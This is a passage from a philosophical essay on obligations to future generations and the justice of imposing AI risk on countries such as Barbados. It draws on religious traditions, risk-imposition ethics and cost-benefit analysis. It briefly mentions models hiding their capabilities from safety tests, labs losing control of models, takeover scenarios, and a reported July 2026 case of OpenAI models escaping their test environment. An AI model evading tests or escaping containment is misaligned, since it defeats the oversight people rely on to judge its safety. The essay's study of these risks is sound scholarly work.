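Jing Iris Hu builds on another of Mencius's examples, in which anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, even if the child were a stranger. Hu argues that emotions people share across times and cultures can lead us to care about people distant from us in time and culture. The example is less helpful for people who do not exist yet, because we cannot see them in danger.

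### Buddhist interdependence

An early Buddhist discourse on loving-kindness expresses the wish that all beings be happy, near or far, born or still to be born. The wish is not limited by family, nation or species.

Modern Buddhists often explain this concern by appealing to interdependence. The Vietnamese monk Thich Nhat Hanh taught that nothing exists by itself, and that a sheet of paper, for example, depends on the tree, the rain and the logger. Historians of Buddhism point out that the older doctrine of dependent origination instead explained how craving and ignorance lead to suffering and rebirth, so that people could escape both. The idea that everything is connected and therefore precious owes a good deal to later East Asian Buddhism and modern Western thought.

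Interdependence also proves less than it seems to. A tapeworm depends on its host, but the host has no duty to keep it alive.

The Indian monk Śāntideva gave a stronger argument in the eighth century. You try to avoid pain tomorrow, although it does not hurt you today. Buddhists deny that any lasting self makes the person who would feel that pain the same person as you. So if that person's pain gives you a reason to act, anyone else's does too. Śāntideva concluded that we should prevent suffering simply because it is suffering, no matter whose it is.

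The Buddhist scholar Paul Williams objects that pain makes no sense without someone who feels it, so compassion requires the persons whose existence the argument denies. A reader could also accept every step up to the last and instead stop worrying about their own future.

### The earth as a trust in Islam and Catholicism

In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth. Many modern Muslim writers on the environment translate the word as "steward" or "trustee" and conclude that humans must answer to God for how they leave the earth. Some scholars, including Jaafar Sheikh Idris, have argued that it means "successor", in which case the verse may mean only that one set of beings follows another. The idea of a trust does not depend on this word, since in another verse the heavens, the earth and the mountains decline a trust that humanity then accepts.

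An early political decision shows more clearly what Muslims might owe later generations. After Arab armies conquered Iraq in the seventh century, soldiers asked the caliph Umar to divide the farmland among them. According to the eighth-century jurist Abu Yusuf, Umar refused because nothing would be left for those who came later. He let the farmers stay and taxed the land, so that it would also provide for Muslims not yet born. Most of the farmers who paid the tax were not Muslims, so the decision was fair to later Muslims but placed much of the cost on another community.

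According to a saying that Muslims attribute to Muhammad, anyone holding a palm seedling when the Last Hour arrives should plant it if he can. Since nobody will live to eat the dates, the duty to look after the earth cannot depend entirely on its benefits to future people.

Catholic teaching also treats the world as a gift to all humanity. In his 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis wrote that solidarity between generations "is not optional, but rather a basic question of justice", because the world also belongs to those who will follow us. He rejected the idea that the "dominion" God gives humans in Genesis lets them use the earth as they please. Francis also thought that people who look no further than their immediate interests tend to ignore both future generations and today's excluded. He asked readers to remember the poor of the future as well as today's poor, who "cannot keep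 on waiting".

Francis left open how a government should choose when it cannot afford to help both.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note written by two Vatican departments and approved by Pope Francis in January 2025, says that the possibility of AI threatening the survival of whole regions, or of humanity itself, demands serious attention. The warning appears in a discussion of autonomous weapons and appeals to the Church's long-standing concern about weapons that kill large numbers of civilians. It is not based on the number of people who might otherwise live in the future.

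Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals in May 2025, two days after his election, that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. In a message to a conference in Rome the following month, he wrote about the next generation, meaning children and young people alive today. He worried about AI's effects on children's intellectual and neurological development, and described an apprenticeship between generations through which young people learn to make mature decisions.

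### Duties without identified victims

Many of these thinkers can avoid Parfit's non-identity problem. To see the problem, suppose a village sells its forest and lives well on the money for 50 years. Two hundred years later the villagers' descendants live on bare hillsides, but they cannot say the sale made them worse off, because without it other people would have been born instead.

For Wiredu, the villagers still failed their ancestors, who preserved the forest for them and whose identity no later decision can change. A Muslim or Catholic who sees the forest as a trust would say they failed God. Śāntideva would consider the suffering bad regardless of whose it was. None of these views requires a victim who would otherwise have had a better life.

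Thompson (2017) offers a secular answer in *The ethics of intergenerational relationships*, arguing that we have duties to future people "because, and only because, they are our descendants or successors". She finds these duties in parents' concern for the children they will have, in a community's wish to pass on its heritage, and in the relationship between citizens of a state that lasts for generations. We can owe something to our successors without knowing who they will be. For example, a headteacher who lets the school roof rot fails next year's pupils, even if a sound roof would have attracted different children.

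This explains why the villagers had a duty, but not how much they owed. They would have had successors whatever they did, and they could have cared about either set. We need a standard to say that they treated the hillside people badly. By Behrens's standard of basic needs, they did nothing wrong as long as the hillside people have enough food, water and shelter. By Wiredu's duty to leave the land in good shape, they did wrong even if those needs are met. Western philosophers who use thresholds face the same choice of standard, so the relationship does not settle it. But the relationship does remove the need to show that the victims would otherwise have been better off.

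The answer works less well across borders. Suppose the forest also protected a village downstream in another country, and floods now threaten the villagers. They are not the successors of those who sold the trees, so they have no claim under a view based only on descent and succession. We could add an ordinary duty not to harm foreigners, but the sale also changed who was born downstream, so the non-identity problem returns. An American government that relied on this view could explain its duties to Americans in 2126 much more easily than its duties to Barbadians in 2126.

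One reply is that family lines mix. A descendant seven generations from now will have up to 128 ancestors in our generation, and one 20 generations from now will have up to about a million. Some of these ancestors will probably be from other countries. Anyone who cares about distant descendants therefore has a reason to care about much of the world, though this reason is weak for the next century or so, because most of a person's descendants may still live in one country during that time.

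Traditions that start from a wider moral community do not need this reply. The downstream villagers are as much God's creatures as the people upstream, and they can suffer as much. Kelbessa reports that the Oromo of Ethiopia extend justice and respect to other species, so it would be odd if they denied them to people across a border.

### How much the number of people matters

A strong longtermist who learned that the future could contain ten times as many people would think it about ten times as important to prevent extinction. The same discovery would not increase the duty of a Haudenosaunee leader considering the faces beneath the ground, or of a farmer who wants to leave the land as good as she found it. They owe later generations a certain kind of inheritance, however many people could exist.

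The duty to future people can grow with the number of people who are likely to exist. Nyamudo cites a United Nations projection that the population of sub-Saharan Africa will reach 2.2 billion by 2054, and infers that governments must prepare more land, housing and health care. Preparing for the people we expect does not imply that a government should try to make the population larger so that more people can enjoy life. Metz, in *Developing African Political Philosophy*, presents African theories based on community or on vitality as rivals to utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much wellbeing as possible.

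Śāntideva is a partial exception, because he thought one person should accept suffering if it would end the suffering of many. On his view, a disaster that hurt a billion future people would be much worse than one that hurt a thousand. But someone who is never born does not suffer, so he gives us no reason to count it as a loss if extinction prevents trillions of future lives. Taken alone, his argument might even seem to favour an empty world. Most Buddhists would resist that conclusion, since they regard a human life as a rare chance to reach awakening.

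The image of generations as a chain gives a simpler reason to prevent extinction. Mbonda writes that each generation must avoid breaking the chain and, above all, being its weak link. A generation that let humanity die out would fail everyone who had kept humanity going, however many people would have followed. It would fail them even in Scheffler's example of worldwide infertility, if it could have prevented the infertility and chose not to.

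A government cannot work out from the image of the chain how much to spend on making a break slightly less likely. A longtermist can at least try to calculate whether cutting the risk of extinction by a thousandth is worth a billion dollars. Mbonda's duty is strict, but like the rights view it needs a rule about which risks are too great. The image can also put pressure on individuals to have children. Mencius blamed sons who had none, and people in many societies blame childless women. Nyamudo defends the freedom to start a family against governments that discourage the poor from having children, but a woman who wants no children needs the same freedom. A community can keep the chain going without requiring every member to have a child.

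## The view that AI risk is wrongly imposed on countries that had no say

The rights view and Mbonda's image of the chain both require a rule about which risks are too great. People alive today need such a rule too, because they also endanger one another. Some philosophers think that risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm, can be an injustice in itself. If they are right, people in Barbados already have a complaint against the companies that build frontier AI, even if no catastrophe ever happens.

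In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to open. The driver asks you and your family whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström was writing in August 2025, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. Nobody could reliably estimate the risk from GPT-5, far more was at stake than in the taxi, and Altman had not asked the people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks each of these differences gave Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had. The point about the stakes is less clear than he suggests, because the benefits of a useful AI model are also far greater than saving five minutes on a taxi ride.

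OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and no disaster followed. Even if the release carried a small risk of disaster, it is not obvious that OpenAI wronged anyone by taking that risk.

### Wrongs without harm

The makers of the atomic bomb took a similar gamble in 1945. Some physicists had wondered whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought this very unlikely, but called for more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge ran the test without knowing this and without asking anyone in Barbados or anywhere else.

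A smaller case shows more clearly what people might object to. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that the company wronged the family even though the car missed the boy.

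One explanation is that the company did not have the residents' consent. Another is that it divided the risks and gains unfairly, since it stood to profit while the residents' children faced the danger. Maheshwari and Nyholm prefer a third, domination, which means that someone else has the power to affect your life and you have no control over that power.

These complaints need different remedies. If the company had paid every family generously, the division might have been fair, but it would still have acted without asking them. If every family had signed a consent form that let the company change the cars' software whenever it liked, they would still have been at its mercy.

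The idea of domination comes from republican political philosophy. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. Maheshwari and Nyholm look for the same features in risk. The people who impose a risk usually have more power than those exposed to it, who depend on them, cannot easily get away and have no control over what they do. Companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona, where the rules were looser, and no law required anyone to consult the people of Chandler.

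Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply this account to AI, and also use self-driving taxis as an example. Passengers depend on the company, but it does not dominate them, because they chose to ride and it must answer to them for how the car drives. Other road users made no such choice. Traffic law sets some limits, but beyond that they can only campaign for a ban. Douglas and colleagues do not object to dependence itself. Patients depend on whoever makes their surgeon's tools, but known rules and a duty to account for decisions can keep that dependence from becoming domination.

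A Barbadian bank that buys an AI model chooses to take on a risk, as a passenger does, and Mottley's kill switch would strengthen its position. But if someone abroad uses a model to attack the bank, or a laboratory loses control of one, Barbadians face a risk they didn't choose, as the other road users do. They have less say than the people of Chandler, who could at least vote in Arizona.

Barbadians have a stronger complaint than Americans if the wrong is domination, but not if it is lack of consent, because Altman did not ask Americans for permission either. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat domination as a matter of degree, and Americans have a little control over OpenAI through their government, while Barbadians have almost none.

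The complaint that risk is unfairly divided fits some AI risks better than others. A factory owner who lives upwind of his chimney gains from the pollution and avoids the smoke. The head of an AI company can hope to avoid a wave of fraud in the Caribbean, but he would die with everyone else if his model caused human extinction. He therefore has less reason to be reckless about extinction than the factory owner has about smoke, though he would still be risking other people's lives as well as his own.

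### Consent from eight billion people

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why consent cannot be the only test. If nobody may expose others to a risk without their agreement, people could block each other's everyday activities, such as driving through town or heating a house with coal. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines whether believers in a right against risk can avoid this result.

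Häggström accepts that informed consent, as doctors use it, does not suit large engineering projects. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it, but nobody can opt out of living in a world with powerful AI. Giving everyone a veto would also favour the status quo, even though someone with a disease that AI might help to cure has not consented to a ban on AI.

We could ask instead, as Rawls did, what people would agree to if they did not know who they would turn out to be. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that philosophers disagree about that too. Rawls thought people would make the worst position in society as good as possible, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever gave them the highest wellbeing on average. On Harsanyi's view, they might accept a small risk of extinction in return for enormous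 gains that they might refuse on Rawls's.

Hansson therefore starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when that right may give way.

### A numerical limit

The simplest answer is to allow any risk below a certain probability. Hansson finds this unprincipled. People who believe in strict rights think stealing even a penny violates a right, so they cannot easily explain why imposing a small enough chance of death does not.

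Regulators still set such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the limit for a catastrophic failure in aviation is one in a billion per flight-hour, and that British nuclear regulation uses figures of one in 10,000 and one in a million per plant per year. Humanity would survive any plane crash or reactor accident, so a limit for extinction should presumably be much stricter.

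AI companies mostly don't set a numerical limit on the risk they will accept. They set capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or they estimate marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's framework did not explicitly state how much risk the company would accept, and recommended giving a maximum as a probability and a severity. Unlike a fixed limit, marginal risk estimates can make every release look harmless while the total danger keeps growing, if each company counts only what its model adds to the models already on sale.

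The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI. He calls the highest chance a person would accept their "Faust parameter", after the scholar in German legend who sold his soul to the devil. He thinks the risk is worth taking because humanity faces so many other dangers that AI might save us from.

Häggström gives no figure for the limit but says it is far below the current risk, which he thinks is well over 10%. Even a one-in-a-million risk, he points out, means an expected loss of 8,000 lives, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not treat that calculation as decisive, because philosophers still dispute whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny chance by an enormous loss. He also warns against applying a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction,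 humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2%, the risk from each release could be no more than about one in 1,700.

The estimates we have are well above any of these limits. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. Häggström also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put existential risk at 10% to 25%. However, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Amodei as speaking of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and he included misuse by people and states. That could cover disasters humanity would survive.

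These figures are personal guesses about AI as a whole, so they do not show that any particular model is too dangerous to release. But nobody can show that a model meets the standard of safety expected of an aircraft, either. Häggström would put the burden of proof on developers, and he thinks they cannot meet it with their current tests, partly because a capable model might hide what it can do.

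Someone also has to choose the limit. If Aaronson would accept 2% and a fisherman in Barbados would accept one in a billion, a company that uses Aaronson's number is still deciding for the fisherman.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson answers that people may expose one another to risk if they all gain from the arrangement. Your driving endangers me, but I am allowed to drive too, and most of us are better off with cars. We can also exchange different kinds of risk, as when each of us lives near a factory that makes something the other uses.

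Hansson requires that each person exposed to the risks get a fair share of the advantages, not just some benefit. He imagines a society whose upper class lives in safety while its lower class does all the dangerous work. Everyone gains, because the lower class is slightly better off than it would be outside the society, but the arrangement is plainly unfair.

Countries could be divided in the same way. The United States and China each expose the other to risk from AI, gain a great deal from their own AI industries, and can put pressure on each other. They are rather like two drivers on the same road, but they may be reckless ones, and Maheshwari and Nyholm think even equals can dominate each other by driving recklessly. Barbados is exposed to risk from both countries and builds no frontier AI that could endanger either. If it gains only slightly from AI, it is in the position of Hansson's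 lower class.

His standard does not require anyone to stop building AI. A company could try to meet it by giving poor countries better access to its models or a share of its profits. But nobody knows the size of the risk, so it is hard to say what share would be fair. A generous company could also withdraw these benefits later, so Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the arrangement must not involve domination.

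### Approval by fair institutions

People can also accept a risk together, through a process that gives everyone a say but no one a veto. Hansson would not call this informed consent, because the people who lose the vote cannot opt out. But we accept that with taxes, and people who lose a fair vote can try to win the next one, whereas Barbadians have no vote on OpenAI's decisions.

Häggström thinks AI companies need democratic consent of this kind. He says it would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well, and that we have nothing like that now. Even such an election in the United States would not be enough, because Americans cannot consent on behalf of Barbadians. Some international body would have to approve the risk, or each country would need some control over the risk that reached it.

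Fair institutions could also set the numerical limit and decide what each country should get in return, decisions that would otherwise be left to the companies. But a vote alone does not make a risk fair, because a world majority might approve an arrangement that left most of the danger with a few small islands. The institutions would therefore also need to protect minorities.

### People not yet born

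A numerical limit on risk is the easiest standard to apply to future people, because it does not depend on who they are or what they would agree to. A flaw that causes a disaster in 2150 counts toward the limit as much as one that causes a disaster next year. But the limit has to cover the combined risk from all generations. If each generation allowed itself a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 generations, or about 900 years.

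A fair exchange of risk is harder to arrange with future generations, because people in 2150 cannot expose us to any risk in return. They could still get a fair deal if we left them medicines and knowledge whose benefits outweighed the accompanying dangers. We got something like this from earlier generations, whose experiments with electricity and flight killed people but made our lives better. However, no inheritance would make up for a permanent tyranny, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to inherit anything. The non-identity problem also makes it hard to say what counts as an "advantage" for someone who would never have been born if we had not taken the risk.

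Future people cannot vote, so institutions can cover them only if someone else speaks for them.

Future people depend on us completely and have no control over us, which seems like domination. But the same is true of every generation in relation to those that follow, and no reform could change it. Maheshwari and Nyholm also admit that their account does not easily explain why it is wrong to endanger babies. They discuss the Chinese researcher He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two embryos, which became twin girls. He hoped to protect them from HIV, but he exposed healthy children to a risk of cancer. They suggest that the wrong may be a failure of care. The same could be true of a company that endangers people in 2150.

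People would have a complaint about domination if they grew up under an AI system, or a group of people using one, that nobody could remove from power. The domination account therefore fits a lasting tyranny better than extinction.

### Inequality as a cause of catastrophe

In *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (2023), Natalie Jones argues that injustice between countries also helps produce catastrophic risk. She thinks researchers have focused too much on individuals who cause disasters by mistake or on purpose, and too little on the economic and political systems around them.

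Jones's main example is climate change. The United States produced about 25% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, while Africa produced about 3%. Many poor countries spend more than a tenth of their government revenue on debt, which leaves less for protection against storms and floods. Foreign companies can also use investment treaties to challenge new environmental rules, and poor governments may drop rules they cannot afford to defend. From the beginning of the climate talks, rich governments treated fairness as an obstacle and pressed every country to cut emissions without offering the poorer ones much help. Poor countries refused, and she blames this for 30 years of deadlock.

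She mentions AI only as a subject for further research, but parts of her argument apply to it. Debt can also stop a government from paying for a cyber response team, and a company might use an investment treaty to challenge a kill switch.

The lesson about deadlock applies less well to AI. A climate agreement can work only if many countries cut their emissions, so poor countries can hold one up. American and Chinese companies build almost all frontier AI, so their two governments could make most of it safer without other countries' help, and might succeed even if they ignored fairness.

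That is less likely if, as Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could influence whether AI causes a global catastrophe. (Singapore is much richer than most countries in the Global South.) Companies could train dangerous models on supercomputers or in data centres in these countries. Developers also improve models using ratings from people there, and local programmers could adapt openly released models in dangerous ways. These countries have also helped to shape international rules before, for example by arguing that public health should come before patents on medicines.

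The point about data centres may become more important if the leading countries tighten their rules, because AI companies might move training abroad, as car companies moved their tests from California to Arizona. For now, little of the known computing power for AI is outside the United States and China. The argument about openly released models depends on developers continuing to release powerful ones, and the argument about people who rate answers depends on whether developers still need them.

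This influence is also very uneven. India could host a large training project or lead a group of countries in negotiations, while Barbados would need allies to achieve much. Influence also has disadvantages. If India let a company train a dangerous model on its territory, it would help expose Barbados to the risk, and Barbadians could make the same complaint against India as against the United States.

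### Benefits and rivals

AI companies can reply that they offer enormous benefits to the world, including people who had no say. If AI leads to a cheap malaria vaccine, a child in Chad may gain more from it than an American shareholder does.

Benefits on that scale matter to the complaint about unfair division, because Hansson's test might be met if poor countries got a large enough share. But the complaint about control would remain. Someone with a kind master is still under his control, and a surgeon who operates on a patient without asking has wronged her even if the operation goes well.

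Maheshwari and Nyholm are not entirely consistent about how much benefits can justify. They say that a dominating risk is likely to be wrong whatever its benefits. But when they answer the objection that their account would condemn driving a car or throwing a frisbee in a park, they say that other considerations can outweigh domination in everyday cases. If benefits can outweigh it there, very large benefits from AI might do so too. Even then, the company would owe something to the people it endangered, just as someone should explain and repair the damage after firefighters justifiably break down your door to save your neighbour.

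Companies also say that if they held back, their rivals would build the same systems, perhaps less carefully. Häggström thinks this helps explain what they do but does not excuse it. He compares their situation to a game in which each player does best by behaving selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off.

A careful company could make the world safer by building first. Suppose its model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a reckless rival's has a 5% chance. If the careful company's success persuades the rival to give up, the risk falls from 5% to 2%. But if both build and the risks are independent, the total risk rises to 6.9%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

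The industry's history suggests that new companies tend to add to the race. Häggström writes that DeepMind's founders wanted to benefit everyone by building AI far more capable than humans. OpenAI's founders did not trust DeepMind, he says, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI did not trust OpenAI. Each new company could claim it would be more responsible than the last, and the result was four competitors.

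A company that builds frontier AI only because its rivals would do so anyway should welcome rules that bind every company. Häggström calls for strict regulation in the United States first, followed by binding international agreements. He doubts that China would be an obstacle, since its leaders are no more likely than American leaders to want to destroy the world.

The reply about rivals also fails to answer the complaint about domination, because Barbadians have no control over the model whichever company builds it. At most, it shifts some of the blame to the American and Chinese governments, which can restrain almost all of these companies.

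## The view that present injustice comes first

People in Barbados could object to an AI company that endangered them, whether the danger was a hacked bank or human extinction. Some critics think talk of extinction is part of the injustice, because it draws attention and money away from people AI is already hurting.

In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, who work mainly in bioethics, compare the effect of warnings about AI and extinction to a Buddhist story. A fruit falls on a hare's head, the hare decides that the earth is ending, and the other animals flee with it until a lion stops them before they run into the sea. They think these warnings make biased algorithms, misinformation and lost privacy look trivial, and that the technology leaders who give many of them have a conflict of interest because they profit from AI. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024),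 a shorter statement of their case, they say that ethics should start by ensuring that people living now can lead minimally good lives, and by tackling global inequalities of wealth and power.

They still want governments to take existential risk seriously. They recommend a "wide-angle lens" that considers it alongside present harms, other global dangers and the possible benefits of AI, but they do not say how much weight each should get.

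Critics of this kind often treat three separate claims as one: that existential risk from AI is too speculative to guide policy, that justice gives priority to people who are badly off now, and that concern for the future crowds out concern for the present. Someone could think existential risk is real and still put the poor first, or put the poor first without believing that anyone has diverted money from them.

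### Harms that safety tests miss

Liz Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, accepts that dangers from frontier models deserve attention. She works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. Orembo separates model risks, such as a system's ability to deceive people or help make a weapon, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses the system and where. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a country where lenders use it to turn away informal workers, or where a welfare office offers no appeal against its decisions.

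Orembo thinks many safety rules depend on working institutions. If a company in France publishes a report admitting that its model is biased, journalists can investigate and a regulator can act. The same report may change nothing in a country with a weak press and no regulator.

Many of her examples do not require frontier AI. Lenders used automated credit scores long before ChatGPT. An institute that checks whether a new model could help a terrorist would not notice a bad credit score. African countries may therefore need different tests as well as more people to run them.

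In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) make a related complaint, that American security policy treats computing power as a measure of danger. A 2023 order by President Biden, since revoked, singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce set quotas on the computing power that many countries could buy. But small systems can be dangerous too. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, and they run on modest chips.

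Gupta and Reddie argue that such rules shift risk onto people in the Global South in two ways. The rules do not cover the surveillance tools that foreign suppliers sell to governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, and those governments can use the tools to suppress dissent. The rules also make it harder for these countries to build their own AI, so they have to rent it from abroad.

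Neither point is as strong as it looks. A rule about large models causes the harm done by small ones only if governments would otherwise have controlled the small ones. The US government announced within four months that it would withdraw the January 2025 quotas, so they had little time to hold anyone back. Still, they were hard to defend as a safety measure when applied to countries that had shown no sign of building weapons, because the quotas sorted countries largely by their ties to the United States.

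### Whether the risk is too speculative

Insurers can estimate the risk of fire from records of past fires, but Jecker and colleagues point out that nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined dangerous AI as AI that had become conscious or self-aware, although a system could do enormous damage without being either.

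The review is better evidence about those papers than about the risk. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024, and they note that much of the debate takes place elsewhere, in blogs, books and commentaries. The search also took place almost two years before OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026.

Not knowing the size of a risk is no reason to treat it as zero. A skater who cannot tell whether the ice will hold has good reason to stay off it. But uncertainty weakens precise calculations, such as Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of how many lives $100 would save.

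If nobody can estimate the odds of an AI disaster, that also weakens some of what Jecker and colleagues say. They find it plausible that threats such as nuclear war and drug-resistant diseases are at least as likely as AI to become existential, and that enormous benefits from AI are at least as likely as existential disasters. Both comparisons require an estimate of those odds. They add that it would be inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons. That may be so, but a government could resolve this by doing more about nuclear weapons.

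### Who is worst off

Someone who accepts that the risk is real may still think justice requires helping the worst off first. But the worst off may live in the future. If AI causes a famine in 2060, a child who starves in it will be no better off than a child who starves today. To put today's child first, we need a further reason, such as that her hunger is certain or that we have closer ties to her.

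Jecker and colleagues suggest a reason of this kind when they describe ubuntu as a "family first" ethic that permits some partiality towards people now alive. But an ubuntu state may put the living first in an emergency without putting them first in general, as Nyamudo's example of the gold showed. Floris gives future people weaker rights than the living but still considers respect for those weaker rights a key moral priority.

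*A Sleight of Hand* (2024), a commentary that supports Jecker and colleagues, calls it a "nifty trick" to let uncertain benefits for countless future people outweigh concrete harm to people today. Jecker and colleagues add that people who never exist are not wronged by never existing. Both objections apply to longtermist arguments that add up trillions of possible lives, but not to the case for preventing a disaster that would kill people already alive, many of them poor.

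Jecker and colleagues also want policymakers to listen to the communities that AI harms. Those communities may not want to put the present first. *Responsibility to future generations* reports surveys in 34 countries in which people were concerned about future generations even if that meant some sacrifice in the present. Richer and better-educated people were only a little more concerned.

Three other researchers, Law, Syropoulos and Earp, defend a "multigenerational bioethics" in the same journal. According to Ethical Psychology's *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* (2024), they acknowledge the worry that strong longtermism, taken to the extreme, could permit us to neglect or even harm large numbers of people now alive. But they want to weigh future risks together with present needs, drawing on several ethical traditions. This is close to the wide-angle lens, so the two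 teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. However, a call for balance doesn't determine how a health ministry should divide a spare $1 million between present needs and future risks.

### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

The ministry's choice would be easier if reducing present harms also made catastrophe less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Kasirzadeh (2024) develops the idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In a "decisive" catastrophe, one extremely capable system takes over or destroys humanity. In an "accumulative" one, many smaller harms weaken societies over years until a shock they could once have survived brings them down.

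Kasirzadeh imagines a catastrophe in 2040 that no single AI system planned. By then, deepfakes have destroyed trust in the news, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. When an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents, markets crash and riots break out among people who no longer believe official information. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

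Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, so such a collapse might not be an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can spread. But the world recovered from COVID-19, so although the pandemic shows that a crisis can spread, it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. The scenario is a stronger argument for catastrophic risk than for existential risk.

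Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms and predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh thinks this is a reason to build better monitoring. Separate bodies could watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do, and a central body could oversee the most advanced models.

If Kasirzadeh is right, a government that fights AI fraud or protects its power grid also reduces the risk of a much larger disaster. But this argument makes some present harms more important than others. A mistranslated prescription could kill a Tigrinya-speaking patient without making global collapse any more likely. Someone who cared about present harms only because they might add up to a catastrophe would neglect that patient.

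### What prevention is worth to people now alive

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety and pollution.

They consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Starting from Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such a catastrophe from these three sources at about 1.85% over the next decade. They assume that the programme would reduce this chance by 0.1 percentage points.

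| Step in the calculation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Chance that an American would die in one | at least 5 in 9 |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
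| Cost of the programme | less than $400 billion |

The 5 in 9 figure is based on a world population of no more than nine billion. The $7 million is the lowest value for a life in the range the US Department of Transportation uses, and reflects how much Americans will pay to reduce small risks of death. The 7% discount rate is at the high end of what American agencies use, which makes the benefits look smaller. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. On the assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

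The least well-supported estimate is how much the programme would cut the risk. Shulman and Thornley think it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 worlds like ours, but nobody can measure this. With their cautious values for everything else, the programme is worth $400 billion only if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.06 percentage points.

About $300 billion of the listed costs are for preventing pandemics, while at most $10 billion are for AI safety and governance. By the same calculation, the AI spending would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but there is no good evidence on whether the spending would achieve it.

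This is a good answer to the claim that only people who care about the distant future have reason to prevent AI disasters. It is weaker against Jecker and colleagues, who are worried about the poor. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected five million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. A cut of 0.5 points would lower the cost to $16,000 per life, which is still four times the $4,000 that Greaves and MacAskill give for saving a life with bednets. Bednet programmes could not use all $400 billion, and the AI programme would also prevent smaller disasters. But the calculation shows only that the AI programme compares well with other American spending, not that it does more good than helping poor people abroad.

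The method also favours rich countries. People with little money cannot pay much to reduce their risk of death. A poor country's government that used the method would therefore put a lower value on its citizens' lives and could justify spending less to protect them.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should push for policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead of a strong longtermist policy. They expect it to reduce existential risk by almost as much. A government that put the far future first might have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care, and voters would reject that.

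### Whether worry about the future crowds out the present

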